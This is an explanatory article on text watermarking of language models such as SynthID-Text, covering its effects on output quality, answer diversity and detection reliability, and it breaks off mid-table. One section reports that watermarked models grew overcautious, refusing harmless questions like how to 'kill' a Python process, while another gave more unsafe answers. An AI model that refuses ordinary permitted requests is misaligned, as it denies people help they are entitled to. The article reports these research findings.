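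*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that once the key is fixed, a distortion-free watermark can't raise entropy on average. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a draw is. In our example, it falls from 0.97 bits to 0.88 after one round. Each further round narrows the choice again, so by the end of a 30-round tournament the key has largely determined which word will win. A watermark can therefore leave the average word probabilities across keys unchanged and still make the model's choices more predictable for any one key.

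### Google's tests

In Google's test on Gemini, mentioned in the previous section, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared how often people pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model but were small enough to be chance.

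The test covered 20 million responses, but the rates are shares of the feedback that people gave, and most people presumably gave none. The test is therefore somewhat less precise than its size suggests, though it would still have detected a watermark that made answers noticeably worse.

The same team also ran a controlled comparison on a smaller model, Gemma 7B. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. If each question had one rating and there were no ties, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points, so a smaller preference could have gone undetected.

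Watermarked and unwatermarked text did not differ significantly on automated benchmarks or in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The watermark increased the time to generate a token by only 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

### Tests by others

Anthropic says its internal testing found that watermarking had "no impact" on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. The company's explainer gives no sample size, measure of creativity or examples, and otherwise relies on Google's published experiments. Those experiments used Google's models, and Anthropic uses its own version of the method. Anthropic's claim is probably true, because the mathematics is the same, but outsiders can't check it.

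The obvious test is to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the same commercial model. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that no company had released such pairs and that users couldn't turn the watermark off. The paper instead tested SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the distortion-free configuration that companies report using. It also compared pairs of unwatermarked answers generated identically except for the random seed, to measure how much answers vary without a watermark.

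The watermark lowered perplexity by an average of 0.3% on each model. On Llama, changing the seed moved perplexity by 1.5%, five times as much as adding the watermark did. Correctness fell by a few points on one model and didn't measurably change on the other. A test with only one or a few keys can produce such a gap even when the average gap over all keys is zero, so this result doesn't contradict the proof, but it is the best reason to run more tests.

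OpenAI's text watermark is optional for business customers, so they could now run the comparison on a commercial model, though the results would apply only to that watermark.

Tests comparing distortion-free watermarks with those that favour some tokens over others mostly match the theory's predictions. *MC²Mark* (2026) proposes a distortion-free watermark and compares it with MPAC, which favours some tokens. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, and a higher score is better.

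| Watermark | Perplexity of summaries | BLEU score of translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.42 | 20.20 |
| MPAC, weaker setting | 6.79 | 20.00 |
| MPAC, stronger setting | 7.42 | 19.03 |
| MC²Mark, distortion-free | 6.37 | 20.65 |

The stronger MPAC setting lowers the BLEU score by more than a point, which translators would probably care about. Text with the distortion-free watermark scores slightly higher than unmarked text, but there is no reason the watermark should improve a translation. The difference is presumably noise, and its size gives some idea of how noisy the other figures are.

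### Safety and helpfulness

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, and a watermark might disturb that balance without making the prose less fluent. Verma and colleagues looked for such changes in seven models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading commercial systems. They tested KGW and Aaronson's scheme, but not SynthID-Text.

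Both watermarks reduced truthfulness, KGW more than Aaronson's scheme. The effects on safety varied by model. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, became overcautious. Its refusals of harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process, rose by 14.2% with KGW and by 43.5% with Aaronson's scheme. Qwen2-7B became more permissive. It refused fewer harmless questions but gave 1.2% more unsafe answers under KGW and 3.9% more under Aaronson's scheme. The rate of unnecessary refusals hardly changed in two other models, from the Llama and Mistral families.

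KGW changes the probabilities, so some effect is unsurprising. The result for Aaronson's scheme is more surprising because that scheme is distortion-free. Verma and colleagues argue that it still restricts the randomness of each draw and so changes the path an answer takes. That can't shift the average over all keys, but it can shift the results for a single key. The opening words of a reply often decide whether it will be a refusal, and they are also the most likely to get the same seed every time. This would explain why one model became so much more cautious and another became less cautious.

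If that explanation is right, SynthID-Text could have a milder form of the same problem, because it also takes its seed from the last few tokens. A provider could test for this before choosing a key, or leave the first few words of every reply unmarked. Google found no sign of the problem in benchmarks and ratings of the models it tested.

Verma and colleagues propose having the provider generate two to four watermarked answers and a second model, trained to judge answers, pick the best. This restored truthfulness and safety to about the unmarked level or better and barely affected detection, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. The comparison also favours the watermarked model, since an unmarked model would improve too if something picked the best of its attempts. The method compensates for the damage from watermarking but doesn't prevent it. To work with Aaronson's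 scheme, it needs a modified version of the scheme that is no longer strictly distortion-free.

### Gruber's objection

Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, argues that a watermark must make text worse "by definition". He points out that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "He leaped at the chance" differs from "He jumped at the opportunity". A good writer picks the word that fits best. If a secret key sometimes leads the model to choose another word for reasons unrelated to the reader, the result can only be as good as before or worse.

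The argument is wrong because models pick words partly at random, so they don't always write their best word even without a watermark. Goedecke explains in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that a model that prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20% will write "grey" a fifth of the time with or without the watermark. Aaronson likewise points out that "the original document", from which the watermark supposedly departs, was only ever one random draw from many possible documents. Mowshowitz accepts that watermarking a model with no randomness would make its output at least slightly worse.

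In the tournament table, the watermark lowers the probability of "grey", the model's best choice, from 0.6 to 0.36 in one case out of four, and raises it by the same amount, to 0.84, in another. Gruber is right that the watermark sometimes lowers the probability of the best choice, but he ignores the equal gain. In Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, Gruber's friend Daniel Jalkut also concluded, without the arithmetic, that steering between acceptable words is as likely to improve a text as to harm it.

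Gruber replied in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*. He said he understood temperature and accepted that some randomness improves prose. But a watermark's randomness serves a purpose other than improving the writing, and he thought it "highly unlikely" that it wouldn't make the writing worse, though he was open to being proved wrong.

The purpose of a random number makes no difference to the text, though. Anthropic compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with moves taken from the digits of pi instead of dice rolls. The game is no worse, but someone who knows pi can tell afterwards how the players chose their moves. A reader who wants the best word every time is objecting to sampling in general, and removing the watermark wouldn't resolve that objection.

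Gruber also thought that if quality were unaffected, the companies would show examples. Google did publish the answers and ratings from its side-by-side test. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* discusses one pair, in which one answer has "respiratory failure" and the other "cessation of breathing". These aren't synonyms to a doctor, since a patient in respiratory failure may still be breathing. But two unwatermarked answers could differ in the same way, so a single pair can't show whether watermarking makes the writing worse.

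### What is left of the objection

The companies caused some of the confusion. Gruber's conclusion is right for red-green lists, which is what he described. Google told the public that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", which is true for any given key but sounds like a red-green list, and omits that the adjustments cancel out on average. Anthropic wrote that the mark relies on choices where either word would be equally good, when it actually relies on choices where the model is undecided. A model may be undecided between a good word and a poor one, and a careful reader will notice when it writes the poor one. The unmarked model makes the same mistake equally often, but Anthropic's wording suggested that the difference between the words didn't matter.

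Gruber and 404 Media are also right that a thumbs-up is a poor test of prose. People press it because an answer was useful, correct or friendly. Hardly anyone would press thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" had a better rhythm. Most users see only one version, so they have nothing to compare it with. Google's side-by-side test avoids this problem, but it covered only requests for explanations, answered by a small model. Neither test involved professional editors or fiction.

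How much this matters depends on whether there is already reason to expect harm from the watermark. With a red-green list, there is a definite reason to expect some, so a test too coarse to detect it offers little reassurance. For SynthID-Text, the proof gives an expected loss of zero, so the tests only have to rule out software errors and an unlucky key. Those faults would probably cause wrong answers, repetition or odd refusals, which users notice. A decline in style too subtle to measure is possible, but it would need a cause that the proof doesn't cover, and the critics haven't suggested one.

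### Code and other exact text

A watermark seems most likely to do damage in computer code, since one wrong symbol can stop a program from working. Anthropic says that the watermark "isn't applied" where only one continuation is right, such as the "4" after "2 + 2 =". This follows from the formula and doesn't require a separate rule. If a token has a probability of 0.9999, no score can change that by more than 0.0001 in a round, and the average change is zero.

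The tournament has little effect where one next word is much more likely than the others, as in the title of a book by Newton, and more effect where several words are likely. Code has more places with only one right answer, so the tournament affects it less than prose. Gruber took Anthropic's remarks to mean that the company values precision in code but not in prose, but the tournament works the same way in both.

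Aaronson mentions some choices that code does leave, such as variable names, spacing, and whether to write c=a+b or c=b+a. One of his readers doubted that these leave much room for a mark in practice, since models copy the conventions of the project they are working on and many programmers use tools that standardise the layout. The marking duty does not cover source code, so a weak mark there would matter little for the law.

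Published tests on code found more damage than this account might suggest, but they used watermarks that alter the probabilities. *MATRIX* (2026) tested one called SWEET, which already avoids tokens where the model has little choice. The share of programs that passed their tests still fell by up to 7.60% on one set of programming tasks and 2.44% on another. *SWaRL* (2026) found that SWEET and a similar watermark significantly reduced the share of working programs. Both papers promote a competing method, so the researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in SWEET, but the red-green calculation with a 1% mistake predicts the same kind of damage.

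### Short answers and light edits

A short text may not contain enough evidence to detect a watermark, because the model chooses few words and some of those choices are nearly certain. Aaronson reported in 2022 that his prototype needed a few hundred tokens, roughly in line with the Code's threshold.

Short answers are watermarked too. The software adds the mark as it generates the text, before the length of the answer is certain, so Anthropic applies the watermark to all text from its supported models. A two-line reply goes through the same tournament as a long report, with the same average effect on its quality, even though nobody may ever be able to detect the watermark in it.

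Similarly, if someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, most of the words in the result are the writer's own, and the watermark can act only on the corrections. The watermark can act on more of a translation, because Claude chooses every word.

### A stronger mark would cost more

SynthID-Text can also give up the guarantee in return for better detection, by using three or more candidates in each match instead of two. With three, "grey" wins 93.6% of the time when it alone scores 1, and 21.6% when only "overcast" does. Its average chance of winning is now 0.588. The table compares a single round of each kind with the red-green list from earlier.

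| Method | Average probability of "grey" | How often the chosen word has score 1 or is green |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.600 | 50% |
| Tournament, two candidates per match | 0.600 | 62% |
| Tournament, three candidates per match | 0.588 | 68% |
| Red-green list, 2 added to green scores | 0.571 | 69% |

A provider can make its mark more detectable by accepting some loss of accuracy. The temptation to do this may grow, because larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, which makes a distortion-free watermark harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues, who note this tendency, add that training on human feedback can have the same effect. Article 50's standards for marks do not include the quality of the writing, although the Act does take cost into account.

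Google and Anthropic both say they use the method that doesn't affect the quality of the writing, and there is no evidence that either has used a different one. They also have a commercial reason to keep using it, because customers who dislike even an invisible watermark would have a much stronger reason to leave if the writing got worse.

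## Does watermarking make a model's answers less varied?

Yes, watermarking makes a model's answers less varied, at least among answers produced with the same key. A distortion-free watermark doesn't change the expected quality of a single answer, but it can make a hundred answers to the same question more alike. The size of this effect depends on settings that the companies have mostly not published.

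### One die for everyone

If one person rolls a die and ninety-nine others copy the result, each person still has a one in six chance of getting a six, but all hundred get the same number instead of a mixture. A watermark with a shared key works partly like this. The software calculates the seed from the key and the last four tokens, neither of which depends on who is asking, so everyone whose answer reaches the same four tokens gets the same scores for the next word.

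A model might choose "grey" with probability 0.6 and "overcast" with probability 0.4. Without a watermark, two answers both use "grey" with probability 0.36 and both use "overcast" with probability 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. One tournament round under a shared key changes that rate as follows.

| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Probability of "grey" | Chance that two answers agree |
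|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.578 |

The average probability of "grey" stays at 0.6, as the proof requires, but the average chance of agreement rises from 52% to about 58%. The chance of agreement rises even when the scores favour "overcast", because both answers are then more likely to use that word.

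Repeating the calculation for more rounds, and for the other schemes, gives these figures for the same two words:

| Method, with a shared key | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.52 |
| Tournament, 1 round | 0.58 |
| Red-green list, 2 added to green scores | 0.65 |
| Tournament, 5 rounds | 0.73 |
| Tournament, 10 rounds | 0.83 |
| Tournament, 30 rounds | 0.97 |
| Aaronson's plain scheme | 1.00 |

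At Google's usual 30 rounds, the key almost completely determines the choice. Raschka's short weather report, mentioned earlier, has seven such choices. If each were a 60/40 choice, two versions of the report would be identical about 1% of the time without the watermark and about 83% of the time with it.

Longer answers, however, diverge. As soon as two answers differ by a word, their last four tokens differ too, so they get different seeds and continue to diverge. They share a seed again only when both reach the same four tokens, for instance in a stock phrase.

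Aaronson is right that a model's answer is only one of many it could have given, so a watermark can influence which one it gives without lowering the answer's quality. But using the same key for everyone steers all their answers towards the same part of the range of possible answers.

### What "distortion-free" promises

Researchers have used the term "distortion-free" for several different guarantees. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) listed Aaronson's scheme among those that systematically bias a model's output, but later papers usually call it distortion-free. Dathathri and colleagues tried to clear up the confusion by defining levels of non-distortion.

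| Level | What stays as likely as before, averaged over keys | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Each next word, taken by itself | An answer can repeat itself, and answers can be too alike |
| One text | Each complete answer | Several answers can be too alike |
| Many texts | Each set of answers, up to a chosen number | Nothing within the set, but the mark is harder to detect |

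Google chose the middle level for its experiments and then for Gemini. In their Nature paper, Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this setting has "some reduction to inter-response diversity", but the main text does not quantify it. They report that Aaronson's method also reduces diversity, and that SynthID-Text preserves more of it when the two marks are equally detectable.

The company that developed the method disclosed the loss of variety in 2024, in the same paper that showed no loss of quality. The two findings are compatible because neither quality test could have revealed that the marked answers resembled each other. In the thumbs-up test, people judged answers one at a time, and in the side-by-side ratings, they compared each marked answer with a single unmarked one.

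### Why a detectable mark costs something

A detector can work only if the watermark makes some words likelier, for the key in use, than they would otherwise be. The designer can choose where this distortion occurs but can't avoid it altogether.

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) treats watermark design as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to make high-scoring words as likely as possible without distorting the model's probabilities beyond some limit. A "hard" limit restricts how far each key can move the probabilities. If the limit is "soft", it applies only to the average over keys, so one key can move the probabilities any distance as long as other keys balance it.

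The ETH Zürich researchers prove that with only a soft limit, and with scores that vary continuously, the most detectable scheme produces the same text every time for a given prompt and key. In the two-word example, suppose "grey" has to come up 60% of the time across all keys. The provider gets the strongest signal if 60% of keys always produce "grey" and the other 40% always produce "overcast". This keeps the average exactly right but leaves no variety under any single key, as happens with Aaronson's plain scheme.

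The theorem doesn't cover SynthID-Text, because the change from one round of the tournament to the next has a hard limit. But 30 small changes can add up to a large one, as the figure of 0.97 shows.

Gloaguen and colleagues then measured the trade-off between quality, diversity and detection power. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, write 100 answers of 200 tokens to each of 100 questions that call for an explanation. They adjusted every watermark so that its detector caught 95% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. They measured diversity with self-BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences the answers to one question share.

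When watermarks were equally detectable, those that gave better-quality answers also gave less varied ones. Aaronson's scheme and a new soft-limit scheme had the best quality and particularly low diversity, while hard-limit schemes kept more variety but lost some quality. The researchers conclude that a watermark called distortion-free should also be tested on repeated prompts before anyone assumes it causes no distortion.

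The trade-off could get worse if providers adopt semantic watermarks, which mark the meaning of sentences instead of the choice of tokens. Aaronson hopes these will be much harder to remove. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) tested several of them by generating 300 possible next sentences for each of 100 prompts. The average difference in meaning between two sentences fell from 0.284 without a watermark to 0.224 with a method called SimMark, a loss of about a fifth, and a version that used random codes lost about a third. These watermarks narrow what the model writes about as well as its wording. Claude's watermark is not a semantic watermark.

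### Asking a thousand times

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, compared two ways of testing a watermark. In the first, which is the usual method, they generated one text for each of 1,000 different prompts. In the second, they generated 1,000 texts for each of ten prompts under a fixed key, then calculated how far each prompt's average score had moved from the average for unwatermarked text, in either direction. The table shows their results for translation, measured by BLEU score.

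| Watermark | Average score, 1,000 prompts once each | Average shift per prompt, ten prompts 1,000 times each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.17 | 0.12 |
| Red-green list (KGW), 2 added | 17.94 | 2.00 |
| SynthID-Text | 20.41 | 2.53 |

In the usual test, the red-green list clearly looks harmful but SynthID-Text doesn't. In the repeated test, SynthID-Text changes the score more than the red-green list does. This is probably because the red-green list makes nearly every translation a little worse, while SynthID-Text makes the results better for some prompts and worse for others. Its effects therefore cancel out across many prompts, but not for someone who needs the same text translated a thousand times.

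This measures drift in the average score, so it reflects lost variety only indirectly. A thousand answers that cluster in one part of the usual range will tend to have a different average from the whole range. Ten prompts is also a small sample. The watermarks took their seeds from the last two tokens rather than the four in Google's setting, which makes shared seeds more common.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no detectable watermark can preserve a model's probabilities when someone repeats a prompt under a fixed key. If the key changes the probabilities enough to be detectable, a large enough sample of answers will reveal the change. The proof assumes that the system handles each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones.

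### When ten answers count as one

Some people ask a model the same question several times. They may take the most common answer, which is usually more accurate than a single attempt, or treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model is unsure. Both methods assume that the answers are independent.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, asking for ten answers to each question. They first tested the version of Aaronson's scheme included in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. On short-answer general-knowledge questions, one model gave ten identical answers 36% of the time without a watermark and 99.9% of the time with vLLM's default watermark. With the watermark, agreement among the answers gave no information about whether they were right.

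Letting the model reason first helped less than one might expect, because two answers can take different routes and still arrive at the same phrase, such as "So the answer is", just before the word that gives the answer. Their last four tokens are then the same, so they get the same seed. Guo and colleagues call these phrases "template funnels". Adding a random string to each prompt didn't solve the problem, because the seed depends on the words of the answer, not on the prompt.

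SynthID-Text did better than vLLM's default but still reduced variety considerably. When the models reasoned before answering the general-knowledge questions, 27% of requests produced ten identical responses, compared with 0.6% under a method that keeps the responses independent. On the general-knowledge questions overall, the accuracy of the most common answer fell by 3.7 percentage points. Across all the tasks, including mathematics, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the ten responses fell by 4.4 points.

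A vote can lose accuracy without each answer getting worse, because ten copies of one opinion count for no more than one. Guo and colleagues give a formula for the variance of such a vote. For our two words, it implies that a single tournament round makes ten answers worth only about five independent ones, and 30 rounds make them worth hardly more than one. This applies only where all ten answers reach the choice with the same four preceding tokens, which is why accuracy fell by only a few points in practice.

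These are the most relevant measurements so far, but they come from models much smaller than Claude or Gemini, run at temperature 1 on tasks with short factual or numerical answers. Guo and colleagues also propose a competing watermark, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem.

### Restoring the variety

The provider can stop answers from sharing a seed in two main ways, and both make the mark harder to find.

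One way to keep answers varied is to store the seeds used in earlier answers. SynthID-Text already checks for repeated seeds within an answer, and Dathathri and colleagues describe an extension that also checks a chosen number of previous answers. The first answer to reach the choice between "grey" and "overcast" would use the key, and later ones would use an ordinary random draw, so any two of them would agree 52% of the time, as they would without a watermark. But the later answers would carry less of the watermark. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, only 53% of the positions in an answer still had it. If a provider stored seeds from all its users and never cleared them, the record would soon cover most common phrases, leaving little text to mark.

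The other way is to use several keys. If the software picks one of ten keys at random for each answer, two answers share a key only a tenth of the time. After 30 rounds, the chance that both have the same word is about 0.57, down from 0.97 with a single key. The detector then has to try all ten keys, which gives it ten chances of a false positive, so the threshold for each key must be higher. Changing the key every month would add less variety to repeated samples, since a hundred drafts requested in one afternoon would all use the same key.

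The next table shows Guo and colleagues' comparison of these methods. The accuracy figures are averages over five models on general-knowledge questions. The detection figures are for one of those models on school mathematics problems, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

| Method | Change in accuracy of the most common answer, in points | Marked answers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's scheme, one key | −6.1 | 51.6% |
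| SynthID-Text, one key | −3.7 | 42.1% |
| A different key for each of ten answers | −0.7 | 33.1% |
| Memory of the other nine answers | −0.3 | 28.6% |
| SOLO | −0.2 | 37.1% |

SOLO, the paper's own method, also keeps a record of the other answers, but it calculates the seed from the last two tokens and two from further back. Answers are less likely to share all four tokens, so more of the text can carry the mark. This recovers some, but not all, of the lost ability to detect the mark.

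Its guarantee covers only answers that one person requests together. If thirty students each ask for an essay on *Macbeth*, the provider handles thirty separate requests under the same key. To prevent overlap between the essays, it would need more keys or a memory that spans users.

### Who would notice

Someone who asks a question once would notice no difference, because the answer has the same expected quality and there is no second answer to compare it with. Most conversations also differ enough that the models seldom choose from the same options after the same words.

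The watermark also should not reduce the range of words in AI-written text as a whole. The key may favour "grey" after one set of four tokens and "overcast" after another, but these preferences roughly cancel over many different phrases, just as they do over many keys. The watermark does make the continuation of a particular phrase more uniform.

A loss of variety matters more to people who generate many drafts. A novelist who asks for fifty opening lines, or a marketing team that wants a hundred slogans, may get more near-duplicates, particularly because short texts have less room to diverge. So may a user who keeps regenerating an answer. Rewording the request should help somewhat if it leads the model to begin its answer differently.

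Watermarking could more seriously mislead researchers who sample a model to find out how often it refuses a request, makes a mistake or expresses an opinion. Their results would describe the model under one watermarking key. Taking a thousand samples would make the estimate look precise but wouldn't correct the error introduced by that key, because all the samples would share it.

Makers of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes to train other models, usually want as much variety as they can get. Watermarking with a shared key would tend to make openings and stock phrases more alike across their data. None of the experiments described here trained a model on such data, so it isn't known whether the reduced variety would make a trained model worse.

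These heavy users mostly reach models through an API, where OpenAI's watermark is optional but Anthropic's is not.

### Compared with preference training

Like watermarking, preference training, in which developers train a model further on human feedback, can narrow a model's answers by making its choices less random. Dathathri and colleagues call this effect mode collapse.

No study seems to measure both losses on the same model with the same test, so nobody can say with confidence which is larger. The answer probably depends on the measure. Suppose preference training raised the probability of "grey" from 0.6 to 0.9. Two unmarked answers would then agree 82% of the time. One tournament round would raise this only to about 83%, because there would be little variety left to lose. A watermark with 30 rounds could still remove most of the remaining variety.

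Preference training changes what the model tends to write under every watermark key, so its effect is visible in a single text. Anthropic mentions, for example, that AI models overuse the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". A distortion-free watermark creates no such habits on average, and without the key, readers can see its effect only by comparing many answers. Preference training is therefore much more likely than watermarking to cause the sameness that ordinary readers complain about in AI prose.

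### What the companies have not published

Google has said which level of non-distortion it used for Gemini, at least in 2024. In its public explanations, Anthropic doesn't say how many tournament rounds or keys it uses, how often it changes the keys, or whether the software keeps a record of earlier answers. With one round and many keys, the loss of variety would be negligible, but with 30 rounds and a single key, it could be as large as in Guo and colleagues' tests.

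If Anthropic's testers judged answers one at a time, the theory predicts their finding of no effect on creativity, and that finding provides no evidence about variety. The company could settle this by asking Claude the same few hundred questions a hundred times each, with and without the watermark, and publishing how much the answers overlap. It could include those figures in the more detailed technical guidance it has promised.

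Outsiders can do part of this themselves by asking the model many times to choose between two equally good words, after various lead-in phrases that have no bearing on the choice. If the preferred word changed with the lead-in but stayed the same for each one, that would suggest a fixed key with many rounds. If the proportion of each word hardly changed between lead-ins, any loss of variety in that kind of choice would have to be small.

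## Can the marks be relied on to identify AI-made content?

If a detector finds a text watermark in a long passage, a particular company's model very probably chose most of the words, but the result doesn't show whose ideas the passage expresses. A machine may still have written the whole text if the detector finds nothing. Detectors that need no watermark have improved so much that the marks add less than lawmakers could have expected in 2024.

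### Detection as a statistical test

The detector checks whether tournament scores are unusually high across a whole text. In the "grey" and "overcast" example, the average score is 0.62 with the mark and 0.50 without it. An average of, say, 0.60 could come from the mark or from luck, and the detector has to distinguish between the two.

Luck matters less in a longer text. The standard error measures how far an average typically strays by chance, and here it is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of choices. For 50 choices it is 0.071, so the marked and unmarked averages are 1.7 standard errors apart. For 200 choices it is 0.035, so four times as much text doubles the separation to 3.4 standard errors.

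The provider then sets a threshold above which the detector reports a mark. With a higher threshold, the detector gives fewer false positives but misses more marked texts, as these approximate figures for the same example show.

| Number of choices | Gap in standard errors | Marked texts found, with 1% false positives | Marked texts found, with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 | 26% | 8% |
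| 100 | 2.4 | 53% | 24% |
| 200 | 3.4 | 86% | 62% |
| 400 | 4.8 | 99% | 96% |

No threshold works well for 50 choices, which is why the Code exempts very short text. But the example doesn't produce the Code's figure of 200 tokens, because most tokens leave the model less choice than 60/40, while a tournament with 30 rounds gives the detector 30 scores per token instead of one.

Predictable text carries a much weaker mark. If the model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, the average score rises only to 0.545, and the detector needs about 1,400 choices to get the separation that 200 gave before. At 99% and 1%, it needs about 118,000. Factual prose and code contain many such predictable choices.

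Repeated phrases can also mislead the test. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research blog, explains that tables, citation lists and standard methods sections repeat phrases, and each repeat produces the same scores. A detector that counted every repeat would treat one coincidence as many separate ones. SynthID-Text removes repeats before scoring, but Anthropic hasn't said whether its detector does.

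### What a positive result means

A positive result means the model processed the words. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

Translation is the clearest case, since an article written entirely by a person carries a full-strength mark after AI translates it. Axios gives the example of press officers who have Claude clean up or translate a release they drafted themselves. BLOPIG's main concern is scientists who write in a second language. Journals that treated a mark as evidence of ghost-writing would penalize these scientists for one of the most legitimate uses of AI. If a student asked Claude to "tighten this up", the text would carry a partial signal that nobody could interpret with confidence.

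Even reformatting a text with Claude can leave a mark. According to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, this probably depends on whether Claude writes the sentences out again or only applies headings and styles to the existing text.

The Act's exemption for standard editing doesn't stop a provider from marking edited text anyway, as the internet-law scholar Lilian Edwards points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026). She thinks it reasonable for Anthropic not to separate edited from generated text at this scale, and advises anyone whose reputation would be destroyed by a Claude mark to avoid using Claude even in part. Some novelists have said they fear a mark would destroy their reputations.

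Anthropic discloses these limits, but UNU points out that a professor, hiring manager or court is unlikely to read the company's help pages before acting on a result. Edwards expects lawyers to argue over what the marks prove, in front of judges who lack both the training and the budget to settle the question.

### How many accusations would be false?

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector flags 90% of the AI-written essays and 1% of the human-written ones. The university then makes 90 correct accusations and 9 false ones, so one in eleven accused students is innocent.

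The share of accused students who are innocent also depends on how many essays AI wrote and how many of those carry a mark. The other rows of this table change one assumption at a time.

| Situation, for 1,000 essays | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote 100, all with the mark | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| AI wrote only 10, all with the mark | 9 | 10 | 52% |
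| AI wrote 100, of which 30 have the mark | 27 | 9 | 25% |
| AI wrote 100, all with the mark, and a stricter threshold finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 1 | 1% |

A stricter threshold is probably worth the missed cases, since a false accusation does more damage than an undetected essay. The threshold is easier to choose for a watermark than for most detectors, because the provider can calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from samples of human writing. But these figures count only errors about whether the mark is present, so flagging a student who had Claude translate their own essay would count as a correct result.

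An accusation can do harm even if it fails. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The investigation cleared the author. No watermark was involved, but a positive result from an official detector would presumably have carried more weight than a chatbot's opinion.

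### Why a negative result proves little

In the third row of the table, the detector clears 964 essays, 73 of which were written by AI. The university learns very little about the students it doesn't accuse, because the chance that AI wrote a given student's essay falls only from 10% before the check to 7.6% after it.

The assumption that most AI-written essays have no detectable mark is plausible, given how much text from ChatGPT and open models is unmarked. Editing also weakens existing marks. Detection of OpenAI's watermark fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed, according to the Rijo article cited earlier.

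Determined users can remove marks, and according to a theoretical result, no watermark can fully prevent this under plausible assumptions. Monash Lens adds that if people came to regard the watermark as the authoritative test for AI, those who knew how to avoid it would escape suspicion more easily than they do now.

### A separate detector for every company

Each company's watermark needs its own detector, so someone who doesn't know which model might have produced a text may have to try several, and each adds a chance of error. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, together they wrongly flag nearly 10%.

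Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured the same problem with detectors that don't use watermarks. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, they trained 23 detectors, one for each version of a language model, and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. When they counted an abstract as AI-written if any detector flagged it, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. Independent errors would have produced a rate of 21%, but the detectors sometimes wrongly flagged the same abstracts.

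The Code allows a public signpost, which would avoid much of this by sending the user straight to the right detector. A shared service that runs every company's test would need a stricter threshold for each one.

The Code also sets terms for using the detectors. Bontcheva and colleagues allow the expert users unlimited free checks, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other people for heavy use. The provider must delete the submitted text immediately after the check. On request, it must supply a digitally signed record of the result, which could help settle disputes about what someone tested. If a company closes, it must hand its detector to the authorities so they can still check old content.

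The Code's list of expert users doesn't include writers accused of using AI. BLOPIG notes that nobody has decided whether students will be able to check their own work before submitting it. At present, a university could hold a detection result that the student cannot independently check.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Pangram and similar tools look for patterns typical of AI prose, so they don't need a key or the cooperation of the company that made the model. Earlier detectors of this type were notorious for wrongly flagging the work of people who write English as a second language. The best ones now rarely mistake human writing for AI text.

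Researchers can test how often detectors wrongly flag human writing by running them on text from before ChatGPT, where almost any flag must be a mistake. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Pangram flagged at least one essay from 0.3% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants, and a rival detector, GPTZero, did so for 0.8%. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the rate per essay was lower. They found no sign that GPTZero, their main detector, flagged international applicants more often. A 2025 audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, which they cite, also found low error rates.

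Three tests of Pangram, an AI-text detector, found no false positives. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 306 scholarly abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested it on 200 human texts of various kinds. The largest test, by Desai and colleagues, used 9,687 texts, but one of the researchers works for Pangram.

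| Test of Pangram | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts found |
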